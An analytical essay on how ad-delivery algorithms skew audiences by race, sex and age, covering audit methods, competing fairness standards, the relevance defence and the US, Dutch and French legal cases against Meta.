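Only a few American states record race in their voter files. Elsewhere, auditors can estimate it from surname and address with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, tested this method on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. They labelled a person Black or white if the estimated probability of that race was above 50%. About 47% of the people labelled Black were white, and another 3% belonged to other groups. Of the people labelled white, 14% were Black.

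These labelling mistakes hide part of any skew in the delivery system. If there is no skew, they do no harm, because both ads go to the same mixture of people. Suppose the system shows one ad to Black people at 87% of the normal rate and to everyone else at 113%, and shows the comparison ad to everyone at the normal rate. If the two groups are the same size and the labels are correct, Black people make up 43.5% of the first ad's audience and 50% of the second's, a gap of 6.5 percentage points.

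With the inferred labels, about half of the people in the "Black" group are not Black. The low rate for one half and the high rate for the other cancel out, so the group seems to get the first ad at the normal rate. The "white" group gets it at about 109% of the normal rate. The auditor therefore measures 47.8% against 50%, a gap of 2.2 points. If each ad reaches about 2,000 people, the z-score is about 4.1 for the true gap but about 1.4 for the measured gap, so the auditor would report no significant skew.

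A higher cut-off for labelling people reduces mislabelling but shrinks the available audience. Raising it to 70% cut the proportion of the "Black" group who were white from 47% to 38%. Imana and colleagues also propose a correction that uses known error rates to estimate the true numbers. In simulations, it detected skew that the uncorrected test missed.

They have not tried the correction on real ads, and it treats the error rates as exact. It also enlarges chance gaps as well as real ones but does not widen the margin of error to match, so it would presumably raise more false alarms. Finally, it assumes that delivery follows people's true race. A system that responded to neighbourhood might treat a white person in a mostly Black area much like their neighbours, and the errors would then have a different effect.

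Google's advertisers have to rely on Google's guesses about users' gender, which sort people into male, female and unknown. Corpus and Koenecke left the unknown group out of their measure of skew, then simulated different gender mixes for it. The results were similar if half the unknown users were men, or if they had the same mix as the known users. If 58% were men, the skew towards men was larger. The simulations do not test whether Google's male and female labels are right, and Google does not publish its error rates.

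There is little evidence on Google's display network, the websites and apps that carry Google's ads. Some comes from a Princeton senior thesis, *Auditing Google Ad Delivery Optimization for Gender-Based Discrimination in Job Advertisements*, for which Wu (2025) ran 61 experiments. The audience was 63% men for ads shown across the whole network, which is the default, and 50% men for ads shown only on YouTube's website. Changing the sex implied by the picture had no consistent effect, unlike in Ali and colleagues' study of Facebook.

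Wu found that placement had the largest influence on who saw the ads. But changing the placement also changes who is available to see them, which paired ads are meant to hold constant. The 63% could come from Google's predictions or from sites with more male visitors.

### What a paired-ad audit leaves open

The audits on Meta's platforms trace the skew to its delivery system, but they cannot identify the prediction or the data responsible. Even a difference in the ads' overall popularity could skew delivery, because two ads that run together face the same rivals but have different chances of beating them. If Facebook's software predicted more clicks from both men and women on the Instacart ad than on the other ad, the Instacart ad could win more of the expensive auctions for women. Its audience would then include more women even though the software predicted no difference between the sexes.

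This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. On Facebook, all three pairs of job ads and all three pairs of neutral college ads skewed in the same direction as the existing workforce or student body. If each pair's direction were a coin toss, all six would match one time in 64. Predictions that differ by group fit the pattern better, though the audits do not establish whether those predictions were accurate.

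The experiments also do not measure how the skew affected anyone. In the neutral Strayer runs, a gap of 6 or 7 points means that Strayer's ad reached a little over 100 more Black people than it would have with the same racial proportions as Colorado State's ad. The researchers could not find out whether any of them enrolled, or which other college ads they saw that week.

The results are also weak evidence of how common skew is. The researchers picked employers and colleges where they expected to find it, so finding significant skew in all nine runs does not mean that Facebook skewed every job ad. They used small budgets and audiences made up mostly of North Carolina voters, and the job ads ran before Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System. A broader sample would be expensive for outsiders. The job-ad audit alone cost nearly $5,000 in advertising and took several months to prepare.

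## When skewed delivery is unfair

The audits of Facebook's job ads established that its delivery system sent similar ads to different proportions of women, but this alone does not show that anyone was wronged. If an ad for running shoes and an ad for a job both reached audiences that were 70% men, most people would worry only about the job ad. To show that a skew is unfair, a critic has to explain how the ad affects the people who see it, who has an equal claim to see it (or to be spared it), and why nothing justifies the difference in delivery.

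Computer scientists have mainly studied who has an equal claim, and have proposed several conflicting standards. Whether the law forbids a given skew is a separate question.

### Several standards, one audience

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible to see an ad for an evening course, and 100 of the women and 300 of the men are interested. The budget covers 400 impressions, one per person, and the system predicts without error who is interested.

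One standard is to give women and men equal shares of the impressions, 200 each. All 100 interested women then see the ad, along with 100 women who don't care about it, but only 200 of the 300 interested men see it. Better prediction would not help the other 100 men, because the system has already identified them as interested.

Another standard is that the ad should reach the same proportion of eligible people in each group. Baumann and colleagues call this statistical parity, and Meta's Variance Reduction System is designed to achieve it. Here it gives the same result as equal shares, but only because half the eligible audience are women. With 500 eligible women and 1,500 eligible men, equal shares would still give women 200 impressions, while statistical parity would give them 100.

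A standard based on interest, which researchers call equality of opportunity, requires that interested women and interested men have the same chance of seeing the ad. Under this standard, the system can reach all 400 interested people, but men get three quarters of the impressions, and a man in the eligible audience is three times as likely as a woman to see the ad. For a job ad, the standard could use qualification instead of interest.

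The last standard requires equal chances for similar individuals, so its result depends on what "similar" means. If it means equally interested, the result is the same as for the interest standard. If it means equally qualified, and all 2,000 people are, everyone must have the same 20% chance. That lottery would reach about 80 interested people.

| Rule | Women shown the ad | Men shown the ad | Interested women reached | Interested men reached |
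|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, or shares matching the eligible audience | 200 | 200 | 100 of 100 | 200 of 300 |
| Shares matching interest | 100 | 300 | 100 of 100 | 300 of 300 |
| Equal chance for all who are equally qualified | about 200 | about 200 | about 20 of 100 | about 60 of 300 |

The group standards conflict because the groups differ in interest, not because of bad engineering. Baumann and colleagues simulated men and women who were equally likely to click, but made women more expensive to reach. Any correction that met one standard then met the others too, so skew that comes only from price fails all of the group standards. If Lambrecht and Tucker are right that price explains the skewed delivery of their science careers ad, we can call that result unfair without choosing between the standards.

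Some standards are weaker than they sound. Predictive parity, for example, requires only that the people shown the ad click at the same rate in each group. Suppose the budget for the evening course covered only 200 impressions, and the system gave 190 to interested men and 10 to interested women. The click rate would be 100% in both groups, but the ad would have reached 63% of the interested men and 10% of the interested women.

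Platforms also have a financial reason to prefer some fairness standards to others. In the simulation where men clicked 4.8% of the time and women 0.5%, statistical parity cost the platform 4% of what it earned from the ad slots in question. Predictive parity and equality of opportunity cost it almost nothing.

These group standards all compare one group with another, so a platform can satisfy them by showing the ad to nobody. In the simulations, when women were much more expensive to reach, the most profitable way to equalise delivery was to show the ad to fewer men without showing it to more women. Philosophers call this levelling down. Baumann and colleagues prevented it by holding the total number of impressions fixed, so the platform bore the loss instead of the users.

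### Similar people who want different things

Group shares can look right while individuals are treated arbitrarily. A system could show every job ad to the same half of the women and none to the other half. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, restate an older rule, called individual fairness, that forbids this:

D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

Here π(i) lists person i's chance of seeing each ad, and D measures how far apart two people's chances are. The term d(i, j) measures how much the two people differ in ways relevant to the ad, such as their qualifications for a job. If d is 0.1, their chances of seeing the job ad can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Someone has to decide which differences count towards d, and that decision involves much of the moral argument, although the formula doesn't show it.

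Ordinary auctions break the rule easily. In an example from *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020), Alice and Bob are alike in most respects, but a highest-bid-wins auction shows one ad to Alice and a completely different one to Bob.

Requiring that equally qualified people have the same chance of seeing an ad can also be too strict. Kim and colleagues discuss a platform with two ads, one for a well-paid technology job and one for children's toys. A qualified parent who would rather see the toys must still be shown the job ad as often as an equally qualified non-parent. An alternative is envy-freeness, under which nobody should prefer another person's ads to their own, but it ignores qualifications, so if everyone wants the job ad, everyone must get it.

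Their compromise allows a departure from individual fairness if the person affected prefers the result. The parent can get more toy ads if they prefer this to the treatment that individual fairness would have required. But the platform has to know what people prefer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately, and that in some settings society may want equal treatment whatever people prefer.

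The compromise also does not guarantee that anybody is better off. In one constructed example, all users would value the same ad, but the platform earns almost twice as much by showing half of them one useless ad and the other half a different useless ad. No user envies another, so this arrangement satisfies the compromise. Individual fairness would have required the platform to treat everyone alike, and the most profitable way to do that was to show everyone the ad they valued.

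*Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) describes a rule that requires less information about preferences. Users choose which categories of ads they want, and everyone who chooses a category gets the same number and mix of ads from it. A woman could ask for fewer job ads, but the ones she saw could not be mostly for cashier jobs while a man's were mostly for engineering jobs.

### The relevance defence

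A platform can reply that a good system should often produce a skewed audience. It can argue that people respond differently to ads and are better served by ads they are likely to respond to, so a system that acts on those differences serves people, and the skew is a by-product. Ng (2025), in *Algorithmic Advertising as a Wicked Problem*, takes no side on whether targeted advertising is desirable overall, but counts matching people with products they want as a real benefit, along with the free services that ads pay for.

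The defence holds only if its first premise is true of the particular ad. In the science careers campaign, women clicked more often than men at every age but still saw the ad less, so the defence fails there.

Even where groups do respond differently, the difference may be too small to justify the skew in delivery. In the earlier example, an auction showed a job ad only to men, but women would have been 40% of the applicants if equal numbers of men and women had seen it. That difference in responses could justify an audience that is at most 60% men.

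The evidence for differences between groups is also limited, because the system records clicks only on ads that it chose to show. Baumann's thesis includes a simulation of a recommendation system with the same limit, in which one group is less interested in the content than the other. The predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group, because the system kept recommending things to it and recording the responses. They stayed poor for much longer for the other group, and eventually improved only because errors in the data occasionally led the system to recommend something to one of its members.

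In a second version, a recommendation made people more likely to click, and the lack of one made them less likely. The system's predictions were accurate at first, but retraining made them inaccurate. It ended up overestimating one group's interest by about 20 percentage points and underestimating the other's by as much. These were simulations with assumed effects, so they don't show how large the problem is on a real platform. But they do show that click data can partly reflect the system's own earlier choices.

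A platform could test whether women and men respond differently to an ad by showing it to random samples of each. That would remove the influence of the platform's own past delivery, but not of people's other experiences before they saw the ad. If few women click on an ad for a welding apprenticeship because nobody ever suggested welding to them, the low click rate accurately reflects their current interest, but it is also a result of exclusion. Using it to decide who sees the next apprenticeship ad would help to continue that exclusion.

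The second premise equates responding to an ad with benefiting from it. This is reasonable for many ordinary products but false for clickbait, which is written to attract clicks from people who will be disappointed by what they find. The premise can also fail when people need something they would be unlikely to click on.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion applies only to individuals taken one at a time. Women owned only 39% of American businesses in 2023, and the state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke did not want its campaign for new entrepreneurs to widen the gap. If men click more on such an ad, a system that optimises for clicks will show it to more men, which will improve the campaign's measured results but work against its purpose.

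The defence of skewed delivery still holds for ads where interest is mostly a matter of taste, the click rates come from a fair test, and a person who misses the ad can easily find the same thing elsewhere. A great deal of advertising meets these conditions, but few of the ads the audits tested do.

### Ads that people are better off missing

Skewed delivery can wrong people by showing them too few ads for jobs or courses, or too many for scams. The standards work poorly for scams because neither requires that there be fewer victims. Equality of opportunity would require that women and men who are likely to fall for a scam have the same chance of seeing it, and statistical parity would spread the victims evenly.

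The best evidence on who gets such ads comes from *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers paid people to install a browser extension that recorded the ads in their desktop Facebook feeds for three months each, between November 2021 and September 2022. The analysis covers 132 people and 32,587 ads, which trained raters sorted into categories. Every month, participants said which of the ads they had seen they disliked and why.

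| Category | Examples | Share of ads disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially prohibited by Facebook | Tobacco, unsafe supplements | 50% |
| Deceptive | Guaranteed monthly income | 49% |
| Clickbait | Celebrity gossip, "click to find out" | 49% |
| Sensitive | Loans, gambling, weight loss | 44% |
| Neutral | Everyday products, local events | 29% |

The researchers called the first four categories problematic. These made up about 12% of the average participant's ads, but they were unevenly spread. 36 of the 132 participants received 80% of the deceptive impressions.

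The problematic share was 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones, after adjusting for sex, race, ethnicity and education (95% confidence interval 2 to 8 points). Women's share was 6.4 points lower than that of other participants, mostly because they saw fewer financial ads. It is unclear whether this benefited them, because the financial category included savings accounts as well as expensive loans.

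Advertisers caused some of this by aiming deceptive ads, clickbait and financial ads at older people more often than neutral ads. To isolate the platform's part, Ali and colleagues looked only at ads whose advertisers had kept the default audience of all US adults. The gap between older and younger participants did not shrink and was an estimated 7.7 points, 4.1 of them from clickbait. The share of deceptive ads was also 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants in these untargeted ads, a difference that did not appear across all ads.

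The study concludes that Black participants saw more clickbait only because advertisers targeted them, but the evidence for this is weak. The estimated gap was 1.3 points across all ads and still 1.1 points among the untargeted ones. The second estimate was not statistically significant because the smaller sample made it less precise.

The results for untargeted ads show that the advertisers' settings cannot account for the whole pattern, but they do not identify what in Facebook's system explains the rest. Older people may click more on clickbait or be cheaper to reach, but the researchers could not see clicks or budgets. The study also measured problematic ads as a share of each person's ads, although what matters for harmful ads is how many a person sees. Somebody who sees few ads in total could have a high problematic share and still see fewer scams than a heavy user.

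Under the relevance defence, showing clickbait mostly to older people because they click on it more would count as a success. This is probably the clearest reason not to accept the defence for ads in general. It is a separate question whether delivering such ads to people who are bad at resisting them is also manipulation.

### Ads as a source of understanding

The discussion so far treats an ad as a good or a harm that the system hands out. Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Distributive Justice* that ads also carry concepts people use to make sense of their lives, and that unfair delivery can deprive people of those concepts. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when people cannot understand or explain an important experience because the shared concepts for it are missing or inadequate.

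Delivery can cause this harm by leaving people out. Campaigns about Alzheimer's disease often target older people, so a younger person with early symptoms may never connect those symptoms with the disease or look for care. Delivery can also cause harm through repetition. Ads about ADHD often present broad checklists of symptoms, and someone who sees enough of these ads may wrongly conclude that they have ADHD.

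The relevance defence is also weaker when people ignore an ad because they do not understand it. A person who does not know that their symptoms have a name is unlikely to click on an ad that uses the name. The system then treats the missing click as a lack of interest and shows the ad to people who already know what it is about.

Quaresmini and colleagues offer thin evidence for the argument. They analysed surveys from 1986 and 1987 that evaluated AIDS advertising, long before software chose who saw an ad. Heterosexual respondents reported less exposure to the campaign than homosexual respondents. People who thought the coverage had been too sensational tended to worry less about AIDS, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of distortion. But the survey question was about newspaper reporting, not ads, and people who were already less worried may simply have found the reporting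 overdone. The paper presents these patterns as illustrations and does not claim to have shown a cause.

It also proposes a formal standard. Delivery is fair if the same proportion of each group sees the ad, and if the people who would understand it have the same chance of seeing it in each group. But a system can meet this standard and still inform far more people in one group than in another. For example, an English-language health ad might have an audience of 1,000 English speakers, who each have a 90% chance of understanding it, and 1,000 Spanish speakers, who each have a 10% chance. If the system shows the ad to a random half of each group, it meets both conditions, yet about 450 English speakers and 50 Spanish speakers learn something from it. A rule about delivery alone can't fix this, because somebody has to translate the ad.

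Regardless of the formula, two groups can receive the same number of impressions but get very different amounts of use from them, so an audit that counts only impressions can miss a real disadvantage.

### Shoes, nursing jobs, loans and food benefits

Skewed delivery is easy to justify when the ad is for running shoes. If more men than women want a certain pair, showing the ad mostly to men wastes less of people's time, and a woman who misses it can still find the shoes in a shop. Showing it to equal numbers of men and women would achieve very little.

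Nursing ads are harder to judge, because fairness depends on the qualifications the job requires. For example, a hospital recruiting licensed nurses might have a budget for 200 impressions and an eligible audience of 900 women and 100 men, all licensed. Splitting the impressions equally between the sexes would show the ad to all of the men but only 11% of the women. Matching the qualified audience would show it to 180 women and 20 men, giving everyone a 20% chance of seeing it. The size of a skew is a poor guide to how unfair it is. If the system then stopped showing the ad to men, women's share of impressions would rise only from 90% to 100%, but every male nurse would lose his chance of seeing the job.

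The case for matching delivery to the eligible audience is much stronger for a nursing school ad. Nobody in its audience needs a licence yet, and men's low interest may be largely due to most nurses being women.

No way of dividing ads for predatory loans among users is fair, and the aim should be to show fewer of them to anyone. Skew still matters because it is worse when the ads go mostly to people who can least afford the loan. But a platform that removed the skew by showing more of the ads to everyone else would increase the harm.

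The cost of fairness is most visible in ads for public benefits. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) studied Google search ads for GetCalFresh, a service that helps Californians apply for food stamps. In San Diego County, about 23% of people below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish, but when Google allocated the budget by default, only about 7% of applications from the ads came from Spanish speakers. Each application through the Spanish ads cost 3.8 times as much as one through the English ads under one bidding method, and 1.4 times as much under another. The researchers could not establish why, though fewer people searching in Spanish may be part of the reason.

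With the more expensive method and about $400 a day, spending everything on English ads brought in a daily average of 36 applications from English speakers and 3 from Spanish speakers. Spending everything on Spanish ads brought in 7 from English speakers and 13 from Spanish speakers. If mixed budgets give results in between, as Koenecke and colleagues assume, matching the 23% would take spending around 42% of the budget on Spanish ads. That would produce about 24 English-speaking and 7 Spanish-speaking applicants a day, a total of 31 compared with 39 from English ads alone.

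The relevance defence does not help decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because a poor family's need for food does not depend on the language it searches in. The researchers asked 1,532 Americans about trade-offs of this kind. Respondents generally preferred to give up some enrolments so that more Spanish speakers would enrol, and this held across age, sex, race and political party. This is good evidence that many people do not want such a system to maximise applications alone. It is weaker evidence about what would be fair, because the respondents were a national online sample and their own families were not among the eight a day that would go without an application.

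## When skewed delivery is illegal discrimination

Many unfair skews in ad delivery are legal because discrimination law applies only to listed traits, such as race and sex, in listed areas of life, such as jobs and housing. A person who never saw an ad has a claim only if the law covers both the trait on which delivery was skewed and the kind of ad.

Direct discrimination means treating somebody worse because of a protected trait. The nearest idea in United States law is disparate treatment, which requires intent but not hostility. An employer who hires only men because customers seem to prefer them still discriminates. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule or system puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. An example is a minimum height that excludes most women from a job that shorter people could do equally well. The closest idea in United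 States law is disparate impact.

Skewed ad delivery could be direct or indirect discrimination. In the earlier example, an auction showed a job ad only to men because the system predicted that they were more likely to apply. If the software used each person's recorded sex to make those predictions, a woman could argue that the platform treated her differently because she is a woman. If it used only clicks and page visits, she would probably have to argue indirect discrimination. She cannot tell from outside which data the system used, because the same people see the ad either way.

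### Who has to prove what

A disparate-impact case in an American court usually has three steps. First, the claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity. The defendant must then justify the practice, in most employment cases by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the defendant succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

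In Europe, the claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. This helps people who complain about an algorithm, because usually only the platform can inspect it.

Neutral targeting makes such cases hard under either system. An employer that asked Meta to show a job ad to all adults didn't select by sex. Meta did choose who saw the ad, but it isn't the employer, and legislators wrote many of these laws with employers, landlords and lenders in mind. Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, binds employers, employment agencies and unions, so anyone suing a platform under it has to show that the platform is one of these.

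The injury is also hard to see. A woman who never saw an ad doesn't know that she missed it, and she may have found the same vacancy elsewhere. Platforms can also offer the relevance defence as a legal justification, and in the United States they can invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet companies from liability as publishers of other people's content.

### Housing ads in the United States

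The federal government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act on 21 June 2022, in its first case about algorithmic bias under that law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists three allegations. The first is that Meta let and encouraged advertisers to use traits such as race, religion and disability to decide who was eligible to see housing ads. The second is that Meta offered a tool, later called Special Ad Audience, that found users resembling a group the advertiser had picked, with an algorithm that could consider race, religion and sex. The third is that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on traits such as race, sex and national origin to choose which members of the target audience received an ad.

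Only the last of these allegations covers ads that the advertiser targeted at everyone. The government argued that the system was disparate treatment because Meta intentionally classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on them. It also argued that the system had a disparate impact because the algorithms affected groups differently. Under the disparate-treatment theory, intentionally sorting people by race would be enough, even if nobody at Meta wanted fewer Black families to see housing ads.

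No court ruled on these arguments. The government announced a settlement on the day it sued, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the court approved it six days later. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads, to offer housing advertisers no targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected traits, and to build what became the Variance Reduction System. It also paid $115,054, which was the maximum penalty under the Act and is less than Meta's Advantage+ products bring in per minute at their 2026 revenue rate.

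The settlement bound Meta under court supervision but set no precedent, so landlords, rival platforms and other courts can still treat the legality of skewed housing ads as an open question.

### College ads in the District of Columbia

The *Complaint* (2025) by the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, accuses Meta of steering ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users. Housing law does not cover colleges, so the complaint relies on the D.C. Human Rights Act, which bans discrimination in places that serve the public, and on a local consumer protection law. The complaint's main evidence is the audit of education ads by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann.

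The complaint also describes how Meta could learn a user's race. Facebook records membership of groups such as "Black Owned Businesses – DMV" (DMV stands for the District, Maryland and Virginia). Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded clicks about students' ethnicity. These facts make it plausible that Meta's software can infer race, but they don't establish that the delivery system uses race. The complaint therefore argues, as an alternative, that the system had a discriminatory effect even if it was neutral.

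On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court denied Meta's request to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would amount to a legal claim. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* therefore determines which arguments can proceed, but does not find that Meta discriminated.

Meta objected that the Equal Rights Center had not identified the consumers it was suing for or alleged how many Black users in the District received such ads. Judge Williams held that Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District were a specific enough class. The number of them who received the ads may well matter later, because the audit used voters from North Carolina.

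Meta also argued that the court should apply the Human Rights Act's separate clause on advertisements, which bans ads indicating that a business will turn some people away. Under that clause the claim would fail, because no college's ad indicated this. Williams replied that the complaint was about how the ads were delivered, not what they said. She accepted that personalised advertising could itself be a service that Meta must provide equally to all its users. If other courts agree, claimants will not have to show that Meta is a college, an employer or a landlord.

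Meta also denied that the complaint described either intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact. Williams found it sufficient that the complaint named a practice, the delivery algorithm, and linked it to a disparity, with Black users more likely to see certain ads. She did not discuss whether relevance could justify that disparity, which is probably the hardest question in the case.

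The consumer protection claim is based on Meta's statement to users that it shows them relevant and valuable ads. The Equal Rights Center says that this is misleading if race partly determines which ads they see. Williams let this claim proceed too. Under the District's law, the claimant does not have to prove that the statement misled anybody.

Meta argued that Section 230 protected it because the lawsuit treated it as the publisher of the colleges' ads. Williams followed a 2024 decision by another judge of the same court, who had held that the immunity covers only harms that originate in other people's content. Here the alleged harm came from Meta's steering, and it would exist even if every college's ad were unobjectionable. Meta would have had nothing to steer without the ads, but that made no difference.

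The distinction is sensible, but not every court draws it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York treated Facebook's recommendation algorithms as part of publishing, and so as protected. At the time of Williams's order, neither the Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had ruled on the point.

Williams gave Meta until 14 August 2025 to answer the complaint, and both sides until 2 September to propose a timetable. To win, the Equal Rights Center will have to prove the allegations that the judge assumed were true. But once a case survives dismissal, the claimant can normally demand internal documents and data, which the researchers behind the education-ad audit did not have.

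### The Global Witness tests

The European cases grew out of tests by Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain. The group explains in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) that it paid to run real job ads on Facebook and chose the objective that shows an ad to the people most likely to click on its link. For the French and Dutch ads, it limited the audience only to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. The wording and pictures were gender-neutral, according to Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann.

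The British figures below come from Global Witness. The results for Dutch mechanics and receptionists come from *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm for the Dutch complainants. Ekklesia, a British news and comment site, published the figure for Dutch chefs and the averages across France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

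| Where | Job advertised | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| | Pilot | 75% men |
| | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| | Receptionist | 97% women |
| | Chef | 79% men |
| Six countries, average | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |

In the Netherlands, one ad reached an audience that was 97% women, while another with the same targeting reached an audience that was 96% men. No single eligible audience could match both, so at least one ad must have reached an audience whose gender mix was very different from that of the people eligible to see it.

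However, the tests were cruder than the paired-ad audits. The ads for the French and Dutch complaints ran for only two days at a time, between February and April 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. Mechanics and receptionists need different skills, and Global Witness did not control for the fact that most trained mechanics are men. The tests also do not separate what people would have clicked on from what Facebook's software assumed they would click on.

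The pattern also varied between countries. Women were 45% of those who saw the pilot ad in South Africa, and only 39% of those who saw the psychologist ad in India. The Indian result reverses the stereotype only if women made up more than 39% of eligible users there. If they made up 30%, the ad's audience would still be skewed towards women. In Indonesia, Facebook's ad manager could not identify the users' gender, so the test produced no usable result.

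In 2021 Facebook essentially gave the relevance defence, saying that its system uses many kinds of information to show people the ads that will interest them most. By 2023 Meta was instead stressing that advertisers may not target job ads by gender. That is a good answer to a complaint about targeting, but Global Witness had targeted everyone and was complaining about delivery.

### The Dutch opinion

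Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann took their results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses complaints under Dutch equal treatment law. On 18 February 2025 the Institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex when showing job ads to Dutch users.

As Prakken d'Oliveira describes the reasoning, showing job ads on Facebook is a service within the meaning of the law, so the company that provides it must not discriminate, even though it isn't the employer. The Global Witness tests were enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination, and Meta failed to rebut it. The tests were crude, but that mattered less than it would have in a scientific study, because Meta had the legal burden of showing that the skew had an innocent explanation.

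The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its advertising algorithm produces stereotyping, and to take measures to neutralise it. A platform with such a duty can break the law by failing to monitor its algorithm, even if it did not intend to discriminate. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* links this duty to the feedback from users' clicks, which can reinforce stereotypes if nobody checks it.

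Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs. The US government's theory in the housing case treats such use of a trait as disparate treatment, but the Institute called the result indirect discrimination. The distinction matters because European law lets a defendant justify indirect discrimination by showing that it pursued a legitimate aim through proportionate means, but allows only narrow exceptions for direct discrimination.

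The complaint also alleged age discrimination, because Facebook had shown the ads to some age groups more than others, but the Institute found none. According to Bannor, Meta had accepted at the hearing that the algorithm uses age as well as gender, interests and location. Using a trait as an input was evidently not enough on its own for a finding of discrimination.

Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, as Anadolu Agency reports, and declined to comment on the outcome. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the opinion is not binding, but that a court would have to consider it if the case went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer, told Dotto that it could also lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change particular algorithms.

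### The French decision

Global Witness and two French women's organisations, one of them the Fondation des Femmes, obtained a similar result from the Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights watchdog. On 10 October 2025, the watchdog concluded that Facebook's system treats users differently by gender and that this is indirect sex discrimination.

The watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job ads non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to report what they had done. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

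If the three months ran from the date of the decision, they ended on 10 January 2026. When Anadolu Agency looked back at the European cases that October, it mentioned the deadline but no response from Meta or further step by the watchdog. The decision was a recommendation, so missing the deadline carried no automatic penalty. A claimant would have to go to court for an enforceable order.

### Disparate-impact law in the United States

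Both American cases relied partly on disparate impact, and the federal government has since turned against that theory. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, and to review pending cases and court settlements that depended on it. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed the parts of its regulations that applied the theory to organisations receiving federal money.

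This matters for job ads because people who want to sue under Title VII must first file a charge with the Commission. Real Women in Trucking (2022), an organisation of women truck drivers, filed one in December 2022, accusing Meta of systematic sex and age discrimination in job advertising on Facebook. Under the new policy, the Commission's willingness to pursue such a charge depends on how far the filer alleges intentional sorting rather than an unintended effect. If the Commission closes a charge, the filer can normally still sue.

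An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Supreme Court accepted it for age discrimination at work in 2005, with an easier defence for employers. It accepted it for housing in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities*, but required claimants to show that a policy of the defendant caused the disparity, so a statistical gap alone is not enough. A paired-ad audit is well suited to showing this cause because it controls for most other explanations.

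The law on credit is less certain. Williams's order in the college case took part of its test from a federal appeals decision about lending, but that court had only assumed for the sake of argument that disparate impact applied to the credit statute.

Some states have moved the other way. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, cover automated systems that direct job ads to particular groups. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act expressly covers practices with a discriminatory effect. So a claim about unintended skew now depends much more on where the user lives and on whether a private organisation or a state is willing to bring it.

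### Sectors and traits the laws leave out

The laws behind these cases differ in which kinds of ads they cover, and for which people. The European rows show the minimum that European Union directives require, and national laws often go further.

| Law | Areas it covers | Traits it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | Housing | Race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status, national origin |
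| Title VII | Jobs | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin |
| Federal age discrimination law | Jobs | Age, from 40 upwards |
| D.C. Human Rights Act | Jobs, housing, education, goods and services | Most of the traits above and several others, including personal appearance and source of income |
| EU sex equality directives | Jobs, goods and services, but not education or the content of advertising | Sex |
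| EU race equality directive | Jobs, education, housing, goods and services | Race and ethnic origin |
| EU employment equality directive | Jobs | Religion, disability, age, sexual orientation |

A housing ad that Facebook shows only to people under 40 does not violate the Fair Housing Act on grounds of age, although it might if the skew also excluded families with children. The EU directives in the table do not require member states to ban that age skew either. Older Americans who receive more clickbait than younger ones have no obvious claim under the federal statutes in the table, because clickbait does not offer employment or housing.

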